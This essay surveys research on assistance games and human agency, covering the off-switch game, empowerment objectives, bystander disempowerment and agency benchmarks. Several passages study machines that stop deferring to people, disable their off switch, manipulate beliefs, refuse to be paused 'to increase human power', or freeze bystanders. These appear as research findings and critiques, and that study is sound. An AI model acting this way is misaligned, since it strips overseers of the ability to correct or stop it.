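When a person and a machine share a reward, the person also has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, even though nobody programs in either as a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, she would make two paperclips when working alone, for a value of 1.04. But if she does that here, the machine might infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the machine can infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. An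 ordinary observer would miss this because it would assume she was doing whatever was best for her at that moment.

### Working through the off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As Russell often says, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to examine whether uncertainty about the objective removes the machine's reason to resist being switched off.

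The machine has three options when considering an action. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the machine off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as an opening move by chance, which determines how much the action is worth to her. She sees the result, but the machine has only the probabilities. Suppose the action is worth +4 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4.

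| Machine's move | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who judges correctly | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 | 2.4 |

Deferring is the better choice because the person stops the action only when it would hurt her, and then the machine loses nothing it values by being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses what is better for her, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could either help or harm her.

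People make mistakes, however. If she judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is more than the 0.4 from acting at once only if e is below about 0.45. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would give the machine no information, so deferring could not beat the better of its other two moves.

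A machine that is certain of an action's value has nothing to learn from the person it could defer to. If it is sure that the action is worth 4, acting yields 4 and deferring yields 4(1 − e), where e is her error rate, so deferring is worse unless she never errs. If it is sure that the action is worth −5, it can switch itself off without asking her.

*The Off-Switch Game* uses a more realistic model of error, in which people are likelier to choose wrongly when little is at stake. When the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring, compared with the machine's next best move, is

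σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, on average, and C is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore benefits from deferring when it is very unsure and her judgement is sensitive to that value. A self-driving car carrying a toddler doesn't benefit from deferring, because it already has a fairly good idea that it should drive safely to nursery, and the toddler's use of an off button would reveal very little.

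### Deference fades as the machine learns

The toddler is an easy case, but the same reasoning applies to competent adults once a machine knows enough. Keep the values of +4 and −5, and let the machine become more confident that its action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
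| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 3.991 | 3.996 | 0.12% |

If the machine were 99% confident that it knew what a person wanted, it would bypass her if she erred one time in 50. If its confidence is justified, she gets more of what she wants on average but has less say in what happens. The machine's uncertainty protects her control only while she can still give it information it lacks about what she wants.

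Designers could make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model makes the off switch the machine's only source of information. A machine that could learn a person's preferences in other ways might disable the switch, learn those preferences and then decide for itself.

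A machine that is confident about a person's preferences at least serves them if its confidence is justified, but it serves nobody if it is mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine can lose its incentive to accept shutdown if programmers make an error in the set of preferences it considers possible. If that set leaves out the person's real preferences, the machine may treat her attempt to stop it as a mistake on her part.

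Even a machine with real doubts can leave someone no way to correct it. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A person building the first shape alone would have to put the next block at the side, while someone building the second could put it at the side or on top. Suppose she wants the first shape and the robot initially thinks there is a 30% chance of that. She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is building as if it weren't there updates to

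0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

The machine still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it completes that one. It would have done the same if she had put her block on top, and nothing she can do at that point gets her the shape she wants.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects a person to choose informative moves. If she places a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first of two shapes, because someone who wanted the second would have built upwards. In the class of games they study, she can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Whether people have any control therefore depends on how a machine interprets them, as well as on how unsure it is about its objective.

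### Does a good machine refuse to tie shoelaces?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell responds to the fear that such machines would end human autonomy. He says that people do not, in the long run, want to be enfeebled or to depend too much on machines. That is a preference, so a machine following the first principle must respect it. It would sometimes tell a person to tie her own shoelaces, as parents eventually tell a child.

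This preference can protect her even when the machine is no longer uncertain. Suppose that in the off-switch game she values making the decision herself at 0.5, however it turns out. If she errs with probability e, a machine certain that the action is worth 4 gets 4 by acting and 4(1 − e) + 0.5 by deferring. It therefore defers if she errs less than 12.5% of the time. A weaker preference protects her less, and if she valued the decision at 0.05, the limit would fall to 1.25%.

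The comparison with parents doesn't fit adults well. Parents are justified in overruling a child partly because the child will grow up and be able to overrule them. An adult who asks for help with her tax return has already made a decision, and a machine that refuses in the name of her autonomy overrides it. To justify refusing, the machine must infer that her request doesn't reflect what she really wants. That inference could be right, since some Claude users immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

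But her behaviour may not show what she wants. Someone who asks for help every day for ten years may want the help, or may want to manage alone and keep giving in. Russell warns that a machine that took every human action as rational would conclude that a chess player who lost had wanted to lose. The machine has to allow for mistakes. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a machine can't separate a person's preferences from her errors by her behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. It also needs an assumption about how people go wrong. If designers choose an assumption that lets the machine dismiss her requests as weakness, it could dismiss her objections in the same way.

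A machine could avoid some of this by asking its user in advance how much help she wants. She might have it explain tax forms but not fill them in, and change that setting if her mother fell ill and she had no time. The machine's refusal to fill in the forms would then be her own choice, because she set it and could cancel it. But she could also cancel it whenever she was tired, so it would do less to prevent enfeeblement than Russell hopes.

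Russell foresees a related difficulty in *If We Succeed*. Machines may offer to stand back so that people stay vigorous, but exertion is tiring, and people may build slightly more helpful machines instead. He calls this slope "very slippery indeed". Competition makes the problem worse. If one company's assistant makes customers do their own sums and a rival's doesn't, many will buy the rival's, including some who say they value mental arithmetic.

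### Preferences that the machine has shaped

The original assistance game assumes that the human's preferences, θ, are fixed, so it excludes the preference shifts that feeds may profit from. Russell lists such shifts as an unsolved problem.

A wish to stay in charge is one of the preferences at risk. Suppose that after ten years of excellent help, the woman who valued making her own decisions at 0.5 no longer cares about it. The machine now acts at once, which is right by her present preferences. This change can happen without anyone intending it, because people often stop caring about things they no longer do.

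*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this difficulty is built into the goal of satisfying preferences. People partly construct their preferences by interacting with a system, so measuring how well it satisfies the preferences they express can't show whether it respects their agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want.

### Whose preferences, when people disagree?

Most machines affect more than one person. Suppose a plan would benefit 90 residents of a town by 1 unit each and harm the other ten by 5 units each. A machine that adds up preferences goes ahead, because the total is +40. It would do so even if it knew every resident's preferences perfectly, so more uncertainty or more questions would not help the ten. They need a right to object, or a vote that the 90 can't simply outweigh.

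Russell leaves this open too, along with several problems that cast doubt on adding up people's preferences. Some people want others to suffer. Some want a bigger house than their neighbour's, and a machine can't satisfy that wish for both neighbours. There is also no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

People would also have reason to exaggerate. If a machine sets an office thermostat by adding up how much everyone minds, someone who slightly prefers a warm room gains by claiming to be freezing. Arnaud Fickinger, Russell and colleagues studied this problem in games with several people in 2020. They found that if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work, they reveal their preferences by how they work, since pretending would lose them too much reward. The result gives an unexpected reason to leave people some of the work, because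 a machine that did all of it would have to rely on what people claimed to want, which they could exaggerate without losing anything.

### Are preferences the right target?

Russell's machine is uncertain about what people prefer, but its aim of satisfying their preferences is fixed. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They reject four assumptions common in the field: that people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, that a machine with one user should satisfy that user's preferences, and that a machine with many users should satisfy some combination of their preferences.

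A preference records what someone would choose but not why. Two brothers might both decline an AI-written eulogy for their father, one because he finds the prose stiff and the other because he thinks a son owes it to his father to find the words himself. Their choices are the same today, but a better writing model would change the first brother's mind and shouldn't change the second's.

Some options are also hard to rank. The woman with the cello-playing granddaughter might once have had to choose between designing bridges and joining an orchestra, and been unable to say which life was better. A slightly higher engineering salary wouldn't have settled it, which suggests that the two weren't exactly equal either. Expected utility requires both lives to be measured on one scale. A machine that scored them and picked the higher would have made a choice that she had to make for herself, and making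 such choices is a large part of agency.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This gives a different answer in the shoelace example. A tutor withholds the solution to a problem because that is how tutors should behave, and he doesn't need to show that the pupil begging for it secretly wants him to withhold it.

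A defender of Russell can reply that a ranking of complete futures already includes the difference between the brothers. The second brother ranks every future in which he wrote the eulogy above every future in which a machine did, however well the machine wrote it. This is a good reply about what preferences can express, but a weaker one about what a machine can learn, because no realistic number of choices would reveal such a ranking. Relying on roles is difficult too, because some roles are new. Tutors have centuries of practice behind them, but nobody has agreed on the duties of an assistant that gives both legal advice and consolation. At present the companies write those duties, as Anthropic does in its constitution. A negotiation among everyone affected would be fairer, though the people with the least power would probably get the least from it.

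### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and colleagues, extends the criticism to institutions. An AI system that perfectly serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with what other people value, so the paper proposes aligning machines and institutions together. It argues that neither preference rankings nor free text can represent values well enough for this, and calls for "thick models of value". These would give values and norms enough structure for a system to distinguish lasting values from passing preferences, account for how people's choices depend on each other's, and apply values in unforeseen situations.

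Suppose a man clicks on celebrity gossip every night, but being well informed is part of how he wants to live. A feed that models his preferences from his clicks gives him more gossip. A thick model would record what he means by being well informed, and could identify a long article on the local water supply as serving that aim. The approach might also help with value capture. John and Shelley, who skipped the opera to get their steps in, did prefer walking that evening. A machine that satisfied preferences would have planned them a longer route. One with a record of why they came to Europe might have mentioned the opera.

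Collecting such values from people seems feasible on a small scale. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values that should guide ChatGPT's answers to contentious questions. The chatbot turned their replies into short descriptions of values, and participants judged which were wiser in which situations. About 89% felt that the process represented them well. But answering questions about values for an hour is much easier than living by them, and the study didn't test whether people were better off with a model trained on the result.

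The main danger in a thick model is that someone has to decide which wants count as lasting values. If the machine decides, it can overrule a person's request by classing it as a passing preference. If the person decides, her control is safer, but the machine is again relying on what she says she wants, which a persuasive machine could influence. A thick model can also leave things out, like any other objective. And a company whose income depends on clicks has little reason to replace them as its measure, however good the alternative.

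### How well do assistance games work?

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because a machine has to plan for every belief it might form about the person. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the calculation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows her own goal, but most games still had about ten possible goals or fewer.

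*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), another paper that Russell co-wrote, raised the number of possible goals above 10^400. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the player's plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to do.

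The researchers trained AssistanceZero with a simulated player, then tested it with real people, who each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
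| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player knocked out a block or two, it removed the rest of the excess. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an assistant trained on human ratings, the method that assistance games are supposed to replace, because that method is hard to apply to the game. They left language models for future work.

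Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), including Zhi-Xuan, the critic of preferences, have since taken that step in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might mean, predict her possible answers to a question, and estimate how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on her. In the off-switch example, a reliable answer would raise the expected value from 0.4 to 2.4, so a question would be worth asking if that burden were less than 2.

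In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In another task, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and relied on their corrections. The users were all language models, though, and real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience.

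Ordinary assistants don't seem to have learned this skill by themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when given more thinking effort, apparently because they used it to improve their answers. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models that handle images and text to ask for clarification when unsure, but the models often failed to recognise when they were. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more when their beliefs were more spread out, though the link was weak, and that GPT-5 asked by far the most.

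*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives the first fast algorithms with a guarantee for games that repeat many times. In the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but only in ways that don't depend on what the assistant does. The paper also proves that when preferences do depend on what the assistant does, there are fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn.

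None of these systems tests Russell's claim about shoelaces, because none could learn that a person wanted to do the job herself. The simulated cooks left all the physical work to the machine. In Minecraft, the reward measured only how closely the house matched the plan, and the researchers treated fewer human actions as a success. Many people play Minecraft because they enjoy building, but AssistanceZero, which could represent a vast number of possible houses, could not represent a player's wish to build part of one without help.

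## Should a machine be given human agency as a goal?

Russell expects a good machine to protect people's agency because they want to keep it. If that wish fades, or the machine never learns of it, nothing else in the machine's objective protects their agency. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that doing what people want is therefore not a safe enough goal, and that machines should treat preserving agency as a separate goal.

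They start from the premise that what people want depends partly on the world they live in, and that capable AI systems would be a large part of that world. They describe an intent-aligned system as one that picks the action it expects a person to approve of most, given her goal. Such a system can do well by finding better ways to reach her goal, or by steering her towards goals that are simpler to satisfy. They expect steering her to become the easier option as human problems get harder.

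A person might not notice that a machine has narrowed their choices. In one leading account of the feeling of control, the brain predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and produces the feeling when the two match. A woman who picks a restaurant from a machine's shortlist and gets the dinner she expected would therefore feel in control, whatever the machine left off the list.

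Mitelut and colleagues call this outcome a necessary result of optimisation, but their argument covers only systems that maximise predicted approval and can influence the person whose approval they predict. An assistant that tries to do what its user wants, without treating her approval as a quantity to maximise, need not have that incentive. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate a reply close to Russell's, that someone who asks a machine to cure cancer implicitly asks it not to take away her control over her life. They answer that people's agency shouldn't depend on what they happen to intend, now or later.

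### Adding up a person's goals

Their formula for a person's agency is a sum over the goals available to her:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

The function f(g) combines how much a goal g would contribute to her long-term well-being with her ability to achieve it. The machine calculates what F would be after each action it might take.

If the values of a person's goals are simply added together, a large gain in one goal can make up for the loss of all the others. Suppose a woman wants to run a bakery, learn the cello and see more of her brother, and each goal is worth 4. A machine's plan would raise the bakery to 12 but leave no time for the other two goals, so the total would stay at 12. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor, ζ.

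As written, the penalty fails in the case it is meant for, when she can no longer reach a goal. If that goal is worth 0, multiplying its value by ζ still gives 0, and the total stays at 12. Penalising the size of each loss would work better. If the machine subtracted twice the value of every loss, the plan would score 12 − 2 × (4 + 4) = −4, below the 12 for leaving her alone.

The full proposal adds up the agency of everyone the action affects and combines it with the machine's ordinary task:

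score of an action = expected human approval + agency of everyone affected

If the penalty for reducing agency is heavy enough, no economic gain could make up for a serious loss of it. Mitelut and colleagues concede that nobody could calculate an action's effects on every goal of every person, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical start. Somebody must also decide which goals promote well-being, because the formula counts only those.

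### Four equal options and a small nudge

To show how options might disappear without any malice, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same long-run value. In the first simulation, she chooses at random while an AI keeps a running estimate of each option's value. The options pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 points with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, and the AI's estimates for the riskier ones swing widely. Over ten runs, it rated the 10-point option best 31% of the time and the 100-point option best 18% of the time.

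In the second simulation, random outside influences shift how much she values each option, and she still chooses all four about equally often. The third adds an AI that suggests whichever option it estimates is most valuable to her. Each suggestion raises how much she values that option by one two-hundredth of the size of the random influences. One option then comes to dominate her choices.

Such a small nudge can matter because steady influences add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. Suppose that at each choice, a random influence moves a value up or down by 1, and a nudge moves it up by 0.005. After 10,000 choices, the random influences have moved the value by about 80 on average, in one direction or the other, and the nudges have raised it by 50. After 40,000 choices, the average random movement has only doubled, to about 160, while the nudges have raised the value by 200.

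Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. An AI that knew only the person's values at the start still narrowed her choices, but by less. A hard limit on how far the AI could move any value kept her choices more varied, though they call this result trivial.

The researchers programmed suggestions to change the simulated person's values, so these simulations show what follows if that happens, but not whether it does. The simulated person can't get bored, notice that she has stopped choosing three of the options, or ignore the advice. The AI also doesn't nudge her to make her easier to satisfy, so the result illustrates a side effect of giving advice, not the strategy the paper predicts. Still, real recommenders give advice many thousands of times, and a hard limit would be easier to enforce than a rule about what the adviser intends.

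### Empowerment

To use the sum over goals, a machine has to know what a person's goals are and what each is worth. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, requires neither. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions and S is the state that follows. I is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions.

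In a room where the result of every action is certain, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. If she can reach eight cells of the floor, her empowerment is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight. If a robot parks a trolley so that she can reach only two, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. She also has to be able to choose between the states. If a faulty lift took her to one of eight floors at random, whichever button she pressed, her empowerment would be 0.

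Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants that don't know what a person is trying to do. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, shut in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant tried to infer her goal from two candidates and one was right, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When her goal wasn't among the candidates, she reached it only 55% of the time. Sometimes the assistant put a block on top of the goal, and she then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue about where the goal was. With the assistant that maximised her empowerment, she reached her goal every time, though she took 4.8 steps.

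They also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could adjust the player's commands but could not see the site. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so they instead measured how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random continuations. When they added a small bonus for this variation to the copilot's reward, the copilot learned to steady the craft, and successful landings rose from 17% to 33%. Players also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

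When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing, because a craft can go almost anywhere from the air but not from the ground.

### What people could do and what they actually do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, adapts the idea to more complicated settings. It replaces empowerment with effective empowerment, which measures the information in the actions a person actually tends to take, not the most that her actions could carry. The paper also proves a link between this quantity and how well people do. If the machine looks far enough ahead, then

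√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions and e is about 2.718. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under the average reward.

The theorem averages over every goal the person might have had, so it guarantees nothing for someone with one particular goal. It also assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that she can eventually reach any state. Real goals aren't spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants to stand in the middle of a motorway.

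Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, alongside a simulated cook that imitated human players:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' quick measure | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

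In tests without human participants, the new assistant scored highest in all three kitchens. However, neither of the other methods clearly beat an assistant that moved at random, which makes the result less impressive. In one kitchen, the new assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's actions more effect.

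The new definition also has a drawback. How much a person's actions vary limits how much information they can carry, so a woman who walks to the same café every morning has no effective empowerment in that choice, even though she could go elsewhere. A machine that maximised effective empowerment would have some reason to disrupt her habits. Klyubin's original measure avoids this problem because it depends on what she could do.

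In 2025, Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied empowerment to language models that help people write code. Their assistant learns to write the parts of a program that a language model can easily predict, then stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. This is the closest of these experiments to ordinary use, but predictability is only a rough measure of empowerment. A beginner may need to write the predictable lines in order to learn, even if an experienced programmer is glad to skip them.

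### The bystander in the corridor

These assistants had only one person to consider. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second person, whom the assistant has no instruction to help. Both people earn a reward for reaching the same square, which they can occupy at the same time, so the assistant can help one without hurting the other.

In one layout, the assistant pushed a box along a corridor, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and did so more and more often as training went on. The same thing happened with four measures, including empowerment, Du and colleagues' substitute for it, and a simple count of reachable states.

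Yang and colleagues then moved the goal and a key around to create 110 versions of the corridor layout. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This 96% rate can't be generalised to other settings, because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same and the researchers had designed the layout with a bottleneck. But homes and hospitals also have bottlenecks, some of which aren't physical. An assistant that books every free appointment at a clinic so that its user can decide later disempowers other patients, as the box disempowered the bystander.

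The obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before. This approach also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which gets harder with more people present.

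### Measuring the power of many people

A plain sum can still trade one person's loss for another's gain. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a measure of human power that discourages such trades. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out a measure of this kind in stages:

1. For each person and each goal she might have, the machine estimates how capable she is of attaining it.
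2. It combines these estimates into a measure of her individual power.
3. It combines the power of different people at one time.
4. It combines the results over all future times, and then over the different ways the future might go.

The machine tends to steer the world towards states with a higher total. Neither it nor the people receive any reward from outside.

The machine's choice depends heavily on how the third stage combines people's power. Suppose two people could each have a power of 3, or one could have 5 and the other 1. If the machine adds these values, both options score 6. If it adds their square roots instead, the equal split scores 3.46 and the unequal one 3.24, so it chooses the equal split. Heitzig and Potham likewise designed their measure to penalise inequality.

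Based on simple examples and a small simulation, they expect a machine with this objective to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. They also think it might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and widen the gap between its own power and that of individual people. They think it is unclear whether to call this behaviour undesirable, because the machine would act this way only when doing so increased total human power.

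A machine given human agency as a goal could still undermine it. If the machine refuses to switch off because it calculates that people will have more power with it running, it takes away their power to stop it, which matters most if the calculation is wrong. Manipulating a person also damages her autonomy, even if it increases the number of things she can do.

The calculation could well be wrong, because it relies on the machine's model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. For example, if the model treated everyone as able to understand a 60-page contract, the machine would count people as able to refuse bad terms and would have no reason to explain those terms. Heitzig and Potham consider tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings crucial.

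### Scoring how assistants behave

Nobody can list all the states that a chat user might reach, so researchers have measured chat assistants' behaviour instead. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they believe support agency. A language model wrote the users' messages, 500 for each kind, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies.

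| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for the crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
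| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The grader took points off for specified faults. Giving a student the complete solution, for example, cost 7 points out of 10.

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall results, and they averaged 59.5% on leaving decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's models were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models were not always better. The Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But on clarifying questions, four of the newest models scored 62–81%, while twelve older ones scored below 10%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier,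 so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but the pattern suggests that support for agency doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

Some of the tests rest on debatable judgements. The tests for value manipulation use invented users who care deeply about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit like money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the money, though a good friend might well do the same. In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the model to decide and gives reasons, such as stress. A model that declines raises the same difficulty as Russell's machine that won't tie shoelaces. Angela, who called her chatbot her big sister, would presumably have had a worse experience with a model that scored well on social boundaries.

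The researchers also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while agreement between o3, the automatic grader, and the average person was 0.58. The grader is therefore reasonably close to average opinion, but people differ a good deal about what supports agency.

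Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not use the scores as targets. A model trained to raise the first score, for example, could learn to ask a question before every answer.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also describe in words how much their models should protect people's autonomy. In Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions it would not make itself, and to support their empowerment by default. They accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

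OpenAI instructs its models, in its Model Spec, not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. In October 2025, the company added that the models should support users' ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These rules are more sensible than any of the formulas because they allow for the difference between a tired accountant and a student. They are also harder to check, because years of help may have changed what a person endorses on reflection. A rule written in words can still become a score during training if a model rates how well each answer fits it.

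### Is measured agency another fixed objective?

A machine that maximises a measure of agency set in advance, with no uncertainty about that measure, fits the standard model exactly. It therefore has the usual problems with proxies, as the hovering spacecraft shows.

The result also depends on what the designers count as a state. The woman behind the trolley can reach only two cells of the room instead of eight. Suppose one of those two contains a screen with 1,000 channels, and each channel she watches counts as a different state. The trolley then reduces the number of states she can reach from 1,007 to 1,001, a loss of less than 0.01 bits instead of 2. A machine could shut her in with the screen and barely lower its score. Forster's Vashti, who has her buttons and several thousand acquaintances in her underground room, would also rate highly by this measure.

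One reply is that agency should be only part of the objective, as Mitelut and colleagues propose. Du and colleagues got their best results in simulated Lunar Lander games when they multiplied the agency bonus by 0.001. But they could find that number only because they could count successful landings, which the bonus doesn't measure, and nobody has a similar count for a whole life.

Designers could also treat agency as a constraint instead of a goal, so that the machine must not leave anyone with fewer options than she would have had without it. A copilot under this rule would get no extra reward for hovering. The rule would also have protected the bystander in the corridor, if the machine counted her as someone who mattered. It wouldn't help the woman with the screen much, because her measured loss is so small.

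The best defence of this goal is that mistakes about a person's options may be easier to correct than mistakes about what she wants. A machine that guesses her goal wrongly may put a block on the one square she was trying to reach. If it has only tried to keep her paths open, she may still be able to get there by another route. This holds only if the open paths include those she needs to correct the machine, and maximising the total number of options doesn't guarantee that. The ability to switch the machine off adds very little to a count of 1,007 states. Designers would do better to protect a short list of particular powers, such as switching the machine off, finding out what it is doing and using another service. That looks more like a list of rights than a quantity to maximise, and it is close to what Mitelut and colleagues suggest as a practical start.

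### Do more options make a life more meaningful?

Even a perfect count of options would leave out much of what people live for. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

Many things that give life meaning work this way. Someone who marries, promises to look after her father or spends ten years learning the cello gives up many other things she could have done. On Susan Wolf's account, meaning comes from active engagement with something worth loving, and a person who avoided every commitment to keep her options open, as the copilot avoids landing, would have little of it.

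A machine that treats all options alike gives a choice of cereal brands as much weight as a choice of careers. It could instead give more weight to the options that matter to the person, but it would then have to learn what matters to her, which is the problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid. It would depend on the same uncertain inferences about her preferences as Russell's machine.

Options still matter to meaning indirectly. A promise to care for a parent means more from someone who could have refused, and a person with only one goal available can't try it, find that it bores her and choose another. A measure of options may therefore help us notice when people are losing something they need to find meaning, even though it can't detect whether they have found any.

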